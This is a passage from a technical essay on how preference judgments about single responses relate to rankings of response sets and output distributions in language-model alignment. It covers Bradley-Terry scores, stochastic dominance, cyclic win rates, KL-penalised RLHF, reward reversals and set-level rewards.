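Half the users prefer response a to b, half prefer b to a, and all are indifferent between a and a′. If users guess when indifferent, forced choices between a and a′ also split evenly. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these item judgments therefore gives all three responses the same score, even though {a, b} contains a favorite response for every user and {a, a′} does so for only half of them.

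Suppose instead that half the users like both a and b, and the other half like only a′. Every average and every win rate between two responses is the same as before, but {a, a′} serves everyone and {a, b} serves half. So no rule that uses only the averaged judgments can rank the two sets correctly in both cases.

The difference matters when users see both responses or can choose between them. If one of the two is picked at random with equal probability, either set pleases half of users on average, so the tie is correct for that average.

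Real users differ in taste. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested a system that assigns each user one model for all prompts. The system gave 53% of users a model other than the best one for the average user, but it won only 55% of comparisons on new prompts. These results concern whole models, but they make it plausible that a single ranking of responses also obscures differences in taste.

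### What the set ranking has to know

If each user either likes a response or doesn't, the value of a menu is the share of users who like at least one response on it. This is Nehring and Puppe's formula with groups of users in place of attributes. Each group consists of all users who like exactly the same responses, and its weight is its share of the population.

Some comparisons require knowing only which groups exist. Foster proposed ranking one menu at least as high as another if everyone finds their best option in the first at least as good as their best option in the second. In the first case above, this rule ranks {a, b} above {a, a′} whatever the sizes of the two groups. It can't compare {a} with {b}, because that depends on the groups' sizes.

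For a menu of two, the developer needs less than a full record of who likes what. The share of users pleased by {x, y} is

½ · (share pleased by x + share pleased by y + share who like exactly one of them).

For a and b this is ½(½ + ½ + 1) = 1, and for a and a′ it is ½(½ + ½ + 0) = ½. Forced choices don't reveal the last term, because an even split can mean either that users disagree or that they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity in preference data. Letting annotators report ties would resolve it here, provided they also say whether each response pleases them.

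With three responses, even complete information about pairs may not be enough. Consider two groups of four users:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 likes | a and b | a, b and c |
| User 2 likes | b and c | a |
| User 3 likes | a and c | b |
| User 4 likes | nothing | c |
| Pleased by any one response | 2 | 2 |
| Pleased by a choice of any two | 3 | 3 |
| Pleased by a choice of all three | 3 | 4 |

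Nehring and Puppe show when pairwise information is enough. Apart from a technical condition, the attributes must contain no cycle like the one in the first group, where a and b share something c lacks, b and c share something a lacks, and a and c share something b lacks. Nehring and Puppe (2003) study the two simplest cases without such cycles, hierarchies and lines. Answers form a line if they differ only in length and each user accepts some range of lengths. The developer can then find the share of users who like at least one answer by starting with the share who like the shortest and adding, for each longer answer, the share who like it but not the next shorter one.

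Without such a structure, the amount of information needed grows quickly with the number of responses. Ten responses have at most 90 pairwise dissimilarities, counting each direction separately, but users who like at least one of the ten can fall into 1,023 different groups according to which ones they like.

Developers can use textual similarity as a substitute. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) describes a method for selecting a set of responses from a larger pool. Its score rewards quality and similarity to the rest of the pool, but for each candidate in the pool it counts only the best match among the selected responses, much as Kreps's formula counts only each taste's favourite. Repeatedly adding the response that raises the score most guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable score. But the score is only as good as the similarity measure. "Take these tablets with food" and "Never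 take these tablets with food" are nearly the same text but give patients opposite instructions.

Records of choices avoid that problem if they include the list of options each user saw. Krause and Oosterhuis point out that without these lists, their mixed model has no advantage over one with a single set of scores. The lists also have to vary, because a thousand choices from the same three drafts don't show what users would have picked if one had been missing.

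## Proofs about distributions of responses

A developer who can calculate or estimate a model's sampling probabilities doesn't have to treat them as unknown. Using them avoids one difficulty with sets, because splitting one good answer into 98 phrasings doesn't change its total probability.

Economists call a distribution over outcomes a lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a lottery over all its possible responses, which makes theorems about lotteries relevant to models. Where a theorem comes only from economics, the examples that apply it to models are inferences.

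### Stochastic dominance

One output distribution stochastically dominates another if, for every level of the item ranking, it is at least as likely to give a response at that level or above. Suppose response *a* is better than *b*, and *b* is better than *c*. A model that gives *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% dominates one that gives them with probabilities 40%, 35% and 25%, because it is more likely to give *a* (50% against 40%) and more likely to give *a* or *b* (80% against 75%).

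A standard theorem links dominance to average value. One distribution dominates another exactly when every utility function that agrees with the item ranking gives it an average at least as high. To see why, number the responses from 1 (worst) to n (best), and let P(k) be the probability of getting response k or a better one. The average utility is then

u(1) + [u(2) − u(1)]·P(2) + [u(3) − u(2)]·P(3) + … + [u(n) − u(n − 1)]·P(n).

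Every bracket is positive, whatever the utilities are. So if one distribution has a P(k) at least as high at every level, its average utility is at least as high too. If the other distribution is more likely to reach some level k, a judge who cares enough about the step from k − 1 to k, compared with the other steps, will prefer that other distribution.

For judges who rank by average utility, the item ranking therefore determines a comparison exactly when one distribution dominates the other. This is rare when there are many responses. If two distributions over n responses are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/n, which is two thirds for three responses and 2% for a hundred. Two versions of the same model have more similar distributions than two random draws, so dominance may well hold more often between them.

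### One ranking, two verdicts

The simplest unsettled case is the earlier comparison of {b} with {a, c}, where a and c are equally likely. Neither dominates, because {a, c} is more likely to give a, while {b} is more likely to give a response at least as good as b.

| Utilities of a, b and c | b for certain | Half a, half c | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | b for certain |
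| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | The mix |

If a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, then b for certain is better than a mix that gives a with probability p and c otherwise exactly when u(b) is greater than p. So if a judge can name the p at which the two options are equally good, that p is u(b). For n responses the developer needs n − 2 such numbers, and they have to come from judgments about groups or gambles, as with uniform expected utility.

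### Why Bradley-Terry scores don't fill the gap

Developers routinely average Bradley-Terry scores, but the model's predictions don't determine whether those scores are the missing utilities. If r(x) is the score of x, its exponential, w(x), gives exactly the same predictions through the formula w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)), so no item judgment can distinguish the two scales. The two scales can rank a mix differently, though. Suppose a, b and c have scores of 2, 1.2 and 0. An equal mix of a and c has an average score of 1, which is less than b's 1.2. The exponentials are about 7.4, 3.3 and 1, so on that scale the mix averages 4.2 and beats b.

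The scores also measure how consistently people choose, which can differ a lot from how much the choice matters. Suppose b and c are the same medical answer, except that c contains a spelling mistake, and 99% of annotators prefer b. Response a adds a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, but some annotators find it too long, and only 60% prefer it to b. The fitted scores of b and c differ by about 4.6, while those of a and b differ by about 0.4. On a scale where c scores 0 and a scores 1, b scores 0.92, so always giving b has a higher average score than giving a or c with equal probability. Someone who cares about patients' safety would prefer the mix of a and c. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object more generally that standard training treats disagreement between evaluators as noise.

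The scores have some justification if annotators' errors are about equally large in every comparison, because people will then choose more consistently when the difference in quality is larger. But other models of choice reject this assumption. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) describes one that Fishburn proposed in 1978, in which how often people choose one lottery over another depends on the gap in expected utility divided by a measure of how different the lotteries are. People in this model always choose a dominant lottery. If we apply the model to single responses, people always choose the better one, however small the difference in quality, so we can't infer the size of the difference from their choices.

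### Win rates can go round in a circle

Developers often compare models by win rate instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, define win rate as the probability that a response from one model beats a response from the other, averaged over the responses both models might give. If everyone agrees on the item ranking, that ranking is enough to determine every win rate, without utilities. Comparing models by win rate also respects stochastic dominance, as *dominance and transitivity* (2023) notes.

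The drawback is that the size of a difference doesn't matter. A model that gives response a 51% of the time and response c 49% of the time beats one that always gives response b, however harmful c is. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, point out that such a rule doesn't account for risk aversion.

Win rates can also form a cycle. Take nine responses, with 9 the best, and three models that each give three of them equally often:

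- {2, 4, 9} beats {1, 6, 8}, because 9 wins all three of its pairings and 2 and 4 each beat 1.
- {1, 6, 8} beats {3, 5, 7}, because 8 wins all three of its pairings and 6 beats 3 and 5.
- {3, 5, 7} beats {2, 4, 9}, because 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4, and 3 beats 2.

Each winning group wins 5 of the 9 pairings. The three groups are the rows of a magic square, so each adds up to 15. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) describes the same effect with groups of sticks, where "longer more often than" need not be transitive even though "longer than" is transitive for single sticks.

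According to Morrison's *Intransitive Dice* (2013), Steinhaus and Trybuła first described such cycles in 1959. Butler and Pogrebna report Steinhaus and Trybuła's result that the smallest win rate in a cycle of three can be as high as 61.8%. Morrison gives a maximum of two thirds for a cycle of four, and *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) reports that dice in longer cycles can come close to three quarters. These are large margins for model comparisons.

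Cycles are possible with four ranked responses but not with three. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example with responses ranked a, b, c, d from best to worst. Always giving c beats giving a 40% of the time and d 60% of the time. That distribution beats giving b 60% of the time and d 40% of the time, by 40% to 36% with the rest ties. But giving b 60% of the time and d 40% of the time beats always giving c, by 60% to 40%.

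Such cycles can occur even if preferences between responses follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the nine responses have scores of 1 to 9, the win rates around the first cycle are 50.3%, 53.0% and 53.0%, although all three models have the same average score. Arena's Bradley-Terry ranking of models assumes that there are no such cycles.

Testing every model against one fixed opponent produces an ordinary ranking, but the ranking depends on the opponent. Against {1, 6, 8}, the model {2, 4, 9} wins five ninths of the time and {3, 5, 7} wins four ninths, so {2, 4, 9} ranks first, but it ranks last when the opponent is {3, 5, 7}.

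### No mix is better than all its parts

Expected utility avoids cycles, and its form comes mainly from the mixture independence axiom. This axiom requires p to be better than q exactly when mixing p with a third distribution is better than mixing q with it in the same proportions. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) explains this as tossing the same coin in both cases. The argument for the axiom is the same as for independence between sets, but it is stronger because here the shared part has the same probability on both sides.

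People still violate the axiom. In the Allais paradox, many people choose the safer of two gambles when both include the same large chance of a prize, but the riskier one when that prize is replaced with nothing.

Mixture independence rules out any strict preference for variety. If m draws from p with probability α and from q otherwise, then m cannot be strictly better than both p and q.

1. Since p is the same as a mix of p with itself, m ≻ p means that αp + (1 − α)q ≻ αp + (1 − α)p. The two sides share the part αp, so q ≻ p by mixture independence.
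2. In the same way, m ≻ q means that αp + (1 − α)q ≻ αq + (1 − α)q. The two sides share the part (1 − α)q, so p ≻ q.

These contradict each other. If preferences are transitive, the proof extends to any number of components by splitting them off one at a time, and it doesn't use completeness.

Preferring a mix of "a female software engineer" and "a male software engineer" to either answer alone therefore violates the axiom, and no utilities for the two answers can represent that preference. Neither better annotation nor asking about gambles instead of single responses would change this.

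The preference can still be reasonable, since it may be about batches of responses. Suppose a batch contains the answers to two requests, and is worth 1 if one answer is "female" and the other is "male", and 0 otherwise. If a model says "female" with probability p, independently each time, a batch is worth 2p(1 − p) on average. That is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and ½ if it gives each answer half the time. A batch would still be worth 0 if one coin toss chose the same answer for both requests.

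Mixture independence therefore holds for lotteries over batches, and fails only if we require each response to have its own value. To reward variety, a developer needs a set-level reward or another term that depends on the whole distribution, as the KL penalty for moving away from the original model does.

### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

In 1982 Fishburn proposed a theory that requires neither mixture independence nor transitivity. Each pair of responses gets a number φ(x, y) for how strongly the judge prefers x to y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). To compare two distributions, the judge averages over all pairs:

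φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y).

The distribution p is better than the distribution q if the function's result is positive. The function is called skew-symmetric because swapping p and q reverses the sign, and bilinear because it averages over each distribution separately.

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) note in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that expected utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Win rate is another special case, with φ(x, y) equal to 1 whenever x is better than y. For the mix of a and c against b, the formula gives ½φ(a, b) − ½φ(b, c). The item ranking shows only that both strengths are positive, so it still doesn't determine whether the mix is better than b. The theory also needs more information than expected utility. Six responses have fifteen pairwise strengths, one of which only sets the scale, while expected utility needs only four numbers.

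Brandl and Brandt derive this form of utility from three conditions: continuity, convexity and symmetry. Continuity means that tiny changes in the probabilities don't overturn a strict preference. Convexity means that if two distributions are both better than a third, so is every mix of them, and likewise if both are worse. Symmetry concerns the geometry of indifference, and Fishburn wasn't sure whether it was a testable claim or a convention.

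The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that someone who has them will pay for one exchange after another and end up where they started. Brandl and Brandt answer that this person could choose a mix at the outset. Von Neumann proved that some mix is unbeaten, so nobody who holds it has a reason to trade. In the nine-response cycle, an equal mix of the three models ties with each of them. (Maximal lotteries apply the same idea to the preferences of a group.) I find this answer convincing for a developer who can send each prompt to a randomly chosen model, but it is little help to a leaderboard that has to rank the models.

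Under convexity, a mix m of p and q can be unbeaten, but it can't be better than both. If it were, convexity would make m better than every mix of the two, including m itself. Becker and colleagues' most general model drops the requirement that mixes of worse distributions be worse and keeps only the requirement that mixes of better ones be better. A judge who values distributions by 2p(1 − p) meets this weaker condition. Becker and colleagues study how to assign objects to people by lottery, but their paper shows that economists can prove useful theorems without ruling out a taste for variety.

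| Way of comparing distributions | Needs beyond a ranking of n responses | Compares every pair? | Can cycle? | Can prefer a mix to all its parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Win rate | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected utility | n − 2 numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Skew-symmetric bilinear utility | Strengths for all pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average value of a batch | A value for every batch | Yes | No | Yes |

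Brandl and Brandt cite Butler and Pogrebna's experiment as evidence that people follow the win-rate rule, but a later analysis suggests otherwise. Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 students to choose between gambles designed to produce cycles. In one set, the three gambles were £10 for certain, a two-thirds chance of £15 (otherwise £3), and a one-third chance of £27 (otherwise £5). Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found that 26 students made the same cyclic choices both times they saw these gambles, but in the opposite direction to the cycle that the win-rate rule predicts. No student repeated the predicted cycle. Birnbaum notes that regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what they could have had, predicts the direction the students chose. Regret theory coincides with Fishburn's theory for independent gambles like these,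 so the data count against the win-rate rule but not against Fishburn's broader theory.

### Stochastic dominance as a training objective

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train language models with stochastic dominance. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate scoring model. DPO gives each response an implicit reward that depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. Training pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's within each pair.

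Alignment via optimal transport (AOT) compares the whole set of chosen responses with the whole set of rejected ones. Its unpaired version sorts the rewards in each set and matches them in order, from lowest to highest. This matching turns one distribution of rewards into the other with the least total movement, which is the problem that optimal transport studies. The training loss penalises matched pairs in which the chosen reward doesn't exceed the rejected one by enough.

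The condition is weaker than the one for pairs. Suppose the chosen responses in two pairs have rewards of 1 and 3, and their rejected partners have rewards of 2 and 0. The rejected response has the higher reward in the first pair, but the chosen group still dominates because its sorted rewards, 1 and 3, are each higher than the corresponding rejected rewards, 0 and 2. A paired version of AOT instead requires the trained model's margins between chosen and rejected responses to dominate the original model's margins.

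Melnyk and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. The model's win rate rose from 17.1% to 31.3% with unpaired AOT and 29.9% with paired AOT, compared with 27.4% for DPO. The methods were about level on other benchmarks. Unpaired AOT did well even though it ignores which responses were compared with each other. However, a win rate against fixed answers doesn't show that the trained model's own output distribution dominates the original's. Neither does the dominance in AOT, which is between rewards for responses in a dataset.

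In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied dominance to sampled outputs. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), scores the harmfulness of responses with a model trained on judgments of which response is more harmful. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, limits the average harm score. RAD instead samples responses from the trained and original models, sorts each model's scores, and requires the trained model's scores to be lower by a given total amount across the sorted lists. Developers can give extra weight to the most harmful responses.

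The requirement is weaker than dominance, because it adds up the improvements without subtracting the increases in cost. Suppose the original model's costs are 0 and 10, equally often, and the trained model's are −30 and 20. The requirement counts an average improvement of 15, which meets the paper's threshold of 10, although the worst cost has doubled. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if such increases vanish, and report that the increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

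The versions of RAD that emphasised bad outcomes had mixed but encouraging results. The cost model classified 55% of the original model's responses as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and between 88% and 97% for the seven versions of RAD. The version that counted only the most harmful responses did best. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, it produced a less harmful answer than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and a more harmful one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The version that weighted all responses equally did slightly worse than Safe RLHF on these prompts.

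*PLOT* (2026) instead uses optimal transport to move a model's token probabilities towards a target distribution. Someone has to specify that target, whereas dominance requires only an order.

In practice, RAD uses the sizes of the differences between costs, not just their order. Stretching the cost scale never changes whether one distribution dominates another, but it changes the differences that RAD adds up. These are differences between Bradley-Terry scores, so RAD's tradeoff between harm and helpfulness depends partly on how consistently annotators agreed about which responses were harmful.

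## Proofs about training on a single reward

When developers train a model on fitted scores, called rewards, they maximise a formula that gives every output distribution a value. The formula therefore ranks all the distributions, even if nobody has asked people how they would rank them.

### Ranking by average reward

The simplest formula is the expected reward, Σ π(y)·r(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y and r(y) is that response's reward. This is expected utility with fitted scores in place of utilities, so it satisfies mixture independence, and a mix never scores higher than all its parts. If one response has the highest reward, the best model always gives that response, however small its lead. If several responses tie for the highest reward, every mix of them is equally good.

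Training doesn't treat those mixes equally, though. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised learner that climbs the expected reward in tiny steps. They prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two responses' probabilities, p₁/p₂, changes at the rate

p₁·a₁ − p₂·a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the amounts by which the two rewards exceed the model's current average. Two equally good responses have the same a. As long as a worse response keeps the average down, a is positive and the more common of the two pulls ahead.

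Suppose a model gives two good responses, each with a reward of 1, 40% and 20% of the time, and a bad response with a reward of 0 the other 40%. Solving the equation shows that when the bad response has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at about 88% and 11%. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to 8, although the expected reward doesn't depend on how they split their combined probability. If all the responses have the same reward, however, every a is zero and the probabilities don't change, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call such collapse inevitable even with equal rewards.

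They fix this by dividing each response's reward by its current probability, so the model can settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards. But Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so these proportions are arbitrary. Rewards of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 33% and 67%, while the equivalent rewards of 6 and 7 give 46% and 54%.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage of training. They then maximise

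J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model's output distribution and KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. This second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise J. So r(y) − β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] must be the same for every response, and solving for π gives

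π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, describes the result as the original model tilted by the reward.

The formula also reveals how J ranks all the other distributions. Solving it for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

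J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every model, so J ranks output distributions by how little they diverge from π*. This ranking is complete and transitive, and only π* comes first. DPO has the same target distribution, π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward, then substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z cancels.

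### Where the spread comes from

For two responses, x and y, the optimum is

π*(x)/π*(y) = [π₀(x)/π₀(y)]·exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β).

The table gives the probability of x at the optimum. In the first two columns of results, x's reward is 1 higher than y's, so under the Bradley-Terry model annotators prefer x 73% of the time.

| β | x better by 1, reference gives x 50% | x better by 1, reference gives x 10% | Equal rewards, reference gives x 10% |
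|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 10% |

The same item judgments can therefore lead to a model that gives the better response less than a quarter of the time or practically always. When the rewards are equal, the trained model has the same 90 to 10 split as the reference model at every β. The spread of responses comes from the reference model and β, and the calculation doesn't use anyone's preferences over distributions.

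The reference model learned from text that people wrote, so its probabilities reflect how often people write something. That can differ a great deal from how often users want to read it, so the probabilities may not reflect users' preferences. Developers tune β rather than deriving it from people's writing.

Unlike expected reward, J can rank a mix above each of its parts, but it favours the reference model's own mix. Suppose the two responses in the last column are "a female software engineer" and "a male software engineer", and people want to see each equally often. An even split has a divergence of 0.51 from the reference, while always giving the more common response has a divergence of 0.11. So at every β, J is higher for a model that always gives the more common response than for one that gives both equally often.

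To make the even split optimal, the developer would have to raise the rarer response's reward by β·log 9, which is 1.1 when β is 0.5. Bradley-Terry would then predict that annotators prefer that response 75% of the time, although they have no preference. More generally, a reward of β·log[target probability/reference probability] makes any chosen target optimal, provided the reference can produce every response in it. Computing this reward requires already knowing the target.

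A developer can also specify the target distribution directly. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) treats choosing a target distribution and training a model to approximate it as separate problems. In one example, the developer requires a gender balance among the people a model mentions. The target is then the distribution with this balance that is closest to the reference.

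Two papers make claims about the penalty's effect on variety that are compatible, though they sound contradictory. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that optimising J correctly reduces diversity, because its target is often highly concentrated. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every response the reference can give keeps a probability above zero. For example, with a β of 0.1 and an even reference, the worse response in the table still has a positive probability but turns up about once in 22,000 samples.

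A small β can also favor a repetitive model over a varied one when no available model matches the target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid responses and 0 for invalid ones. The ideal is the reference model with its invalid responses removed, which keeps all the variety among the valid ones. Suppose the developer can't get that ideal and has only two models to choose from. One gives many different valid responses, but 2% of its responses are invalid, and it has a divergence of 1. The other repeats a single valid response and has a divergence of 5. Their values are 0.98 − β and 1 − 5β, so the repetitive model ranks higher whenever β is below 0.005.

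### A reward that contradicts every annotator

The rewards discussed so far agree with the item judgments. But in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that a fitted reward can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. Their theorem covers rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features, fitted by Bradley-Terry or by many other methods that penalise disagreement with the annotators.

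A reward that is a weighted sum of features can't express every ranking. In the simplest case, from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, three responses have a single feature with values of 0, 1 and 2. The reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can't produce four of the six possible rankings.

Ge and colleagues' counterexample has six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that four are enough. For example, let the responses have these two features:

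- a: 2 and 1
- b: 1 and 1
- c: 0 and 0
- d: −0.01 and 0.005

Two thirds of the annotators rank the responses a, b, d, c from best to worst, and the other third rank them d, c, b, a. Both groups could be scoring responses by a weighted sum of the features, with weights of 1 and 3 in the first group and −1 and 0 in the second. Everyone prefers d to c, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives weights of about 0.34 and 0.19, so d scores about −0.002, slightly below c's score of 0.

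The fit has only two weights to match all the judgments. The annotators disagree about all the other pairs, and the features differ much more within those pairs, so they largely determine the weights. Ranking c and d the wrong way round adds almost nothing to the penalty because their features are almost the same.

If every response could have its own score, Bradley-Terry fitting would agree with unanimous judgments, as Ge and colleagues note. But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it needs a formula based on features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that some collection of judgments still produces a reversal under more flexible formulas, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two (and suitably bounded weights).

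They recover unanimity by changing the data instead. A weighted sum of features fitted to the comparisons respects every unanimous preference, even about responses nobody has compared, if the compared pairs differ in every direction of the feature space equally often and always by the same amount. It can still go against a majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault, because a rule that follows every majority would have to switch completely when one group's share passes 50%.

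*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives each response a separate allowance, which restores unanimity without new data but doesn't carry over to new responses. The paper therefore also proposes a fitting method that directly penalises each comparison the weighted sum ranks incorrectly. On a real dataset that records each annotator's choices, this method produced about 16% fewer violations than Bradley-Terry fitting.

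The proofs don't establish how common reversals are in large reward models, and the two responses in the example above have nearly identical features. But when a reversal happens, even the extension rule fails. A model that always gives c earns more reward than one that always gives d, although everyone prefers d.

### Reading a distribution from item judgments

Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, assume that an ideal output distribution exists and that item judgments reveal it. If q(a) is the ideal probability of response a, their assumption is

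P(a beats b) = q(a)^γ / (q(a)^γ + q(b)^γ),

where γ is a positive number. This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores of γ·log q. A developer can therefore fit scores r as usual and recover the ideal distribution, because q(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/γ). With a γ of 1, a response that wins 73% of its comparisons with the only alternative should make up 73% of the model's output.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025), a later version of the paper, develops three training methods from this assumption. The first fits the language model's probabilities directly to the judgments. The second fits them to the preference probabilities that a reward model predicts. The third is the usual RLHF formula with an added bonus for spreading out responses. For all three, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the divergence from the ideal distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of judgments. The proof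 requires that the model can represent the ideal distribution and that the judged responses cover it well enough.

Standard RLHF has no such guarantee, even if the assumption is true. With a fixed β, the penalty keeps the model near the reference no matter how many judgments the developer collects. If β shrinks to zero as the data grow, the model ends up giving a single response. In a small simulation, the error of standard RLHF levelled off above zero even with the best β for each amount of data.

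The assumption supplies a link between item judgments and distributions that the judgments don't provide. Suppose 53.8% of annotators prefer an answer that calls education spending a top priority to one that doesn't. If γ is 1, the model should give the first answer 53.8% of the time, but if γ is 0.5, it should do so 57.6% of the time. Both values fit the judgments equally well, so the developer has to choose γ on other grounds.

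A second difficulty is that the assumption favors answers that can be phrased in more ways. Suppose one answer has 98 phrasings, another has only one, and annotators like all 99 texts equally. The assumption then gives each text a probability of 1/99, so the first answer takes up about 99% of the output. The optimum with a KL penalty avoids this because, when the rewards are equal, it keeps the reference model's total probability for each answer.

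The assumption also ties how often a response should appear to how often it wins. People who all agree that one joke is better than another may still want to hear the worse one occasionally, and no value of q can represent that preference.

*Beyond RLHF* argues, reasonably, that its approach makes the hidden assumptions of existing methods explicit. Its formula for q is the same as the optimum with a KL penalty, except that γ replaces β and the reference gives every response the same probability. The methods work at least as well as their rivals on ordinary tests. On a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the third method's summaries beat human-written ones in 84% of comparisons, against 82% for standard RLHF. But win rates don't measure whether the model has learned a distribution that anyone wanted.

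### Rewarding a set of samples

Set reinforcement learning gives one reward to a whole group of samples. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as maximising the expected value of

f(y₁, …, yₙ),

where y₁ to yₙ are independent samples from the model and f is a set-level reward. The definition excludes any f that some fixed reward for single responses could replace without changing the expected value for any model. Averaging the rewards of the n samples is therefore not set reinforcement learning, because the result is the ordinary expected reward. Adding them up just multiplies it by n.

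The earlier example of a batch of two software engineers, which has a reward of 1 only if it contains one woman and one man, does qualify. If a model outputs "female" with probability p and "male" otherwise, the average reward is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, so fixed rewards for the two single answers would both have to be 0 to match it. But then the average reward for an even mix would also be 0 instead of ½.

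Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) note in *Poly-EPO* that one can always score a response by the average value of the groups it would join. In this example, "female" would score 1 − p, the chance that the other answer is "male". That score changes whenever the model changes, so an annotator couldn't determine it by looking at two answers.

The result is similar for the two kinds of user, where half like only response a and half like only response b. Two samples from an even mix include a response that a randomly chosen user likes with probability ¾. A model that always gives the same response satisfies that user with probability ½. These models have the same expected reward. Training with a KL penalty would leave unchanged a reference model that gives one response 90% of the time and the other 10%, and two samples from that model include a response the user likes with probability 0.59.

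If the groups are unequal, the best mix depends on how many samples each user sees. Suppose 60% of users like only a and 40% like only b. For n samples, with n at least two, the share of users who get something they like is highest when

p/(1 − p) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/(n − 1)),

where p is the probability of a. With one sample, the model should always give a. With two, it should give a 60% of the time, which pleases 76% of users, and with eight, only about 51% of the time. By comparison, the KL-penalised optimum with an even reference and a β of 0.1 gives a about 98% of the time, so two samples please only 61% of users.

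To train on f, Orney and colleagues draw a pool of responses, form smaller groups from it and score each group. Each response then receives the average score of the groups containing it, minus the average score of all the groups. For example, if the pool contains a twice and b once, and users are again split evenly between a and b, the pair {a, a} pleases half of them and scores 1/2. The two pairs containing b please everyone and score 1, so the average score is 5/6. Each copy of a receives −1/12 and b receives +1/6. Training therefore makes b more likely, although a and b are equally popular.

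### What a set-level reward assumes

To write down f, a developer must decide how much to value variety. Hamid and colleagues multiply a group's average reward by a measure of its diversity. Suppose this measure is 0 when two solutions to a maths problem use the same strategy and 1 when they use different ones. Two correct solutions with the same strategy then score 0, while a correct solution and a failed attempt with a different strategy score ½. This may be sensible during training, since the failed strategy could work later, and Orney and colleagues intend failed but novel attempts to earn credit. But this score would be a poor way to choose what to show a student who reads only one solution.

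*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) scores a group of attempts without measuring its diversity. A model reads the whole group and writes a final answer, and the group's score is the expected reward of that answer. The developer still has to know how to score the final answer, and the reward suits only groups that someone will combine in this way.

When responses go straight to users, f depends on how many responses each user will see, what the user will do with them, and whether the same people like a and b. The developer needs to know these facts, which item judgments don't record.

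How the model draws its samples also matters. Offering a and b together would please every user, but two independent samples from an even mix are identical half the time, so they please only three quarters of users on average. No other mix of a and b does better, so a developer who wants to please everyone with two responses has to choose them as a pair.

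## Proofs about training on many people's judgments

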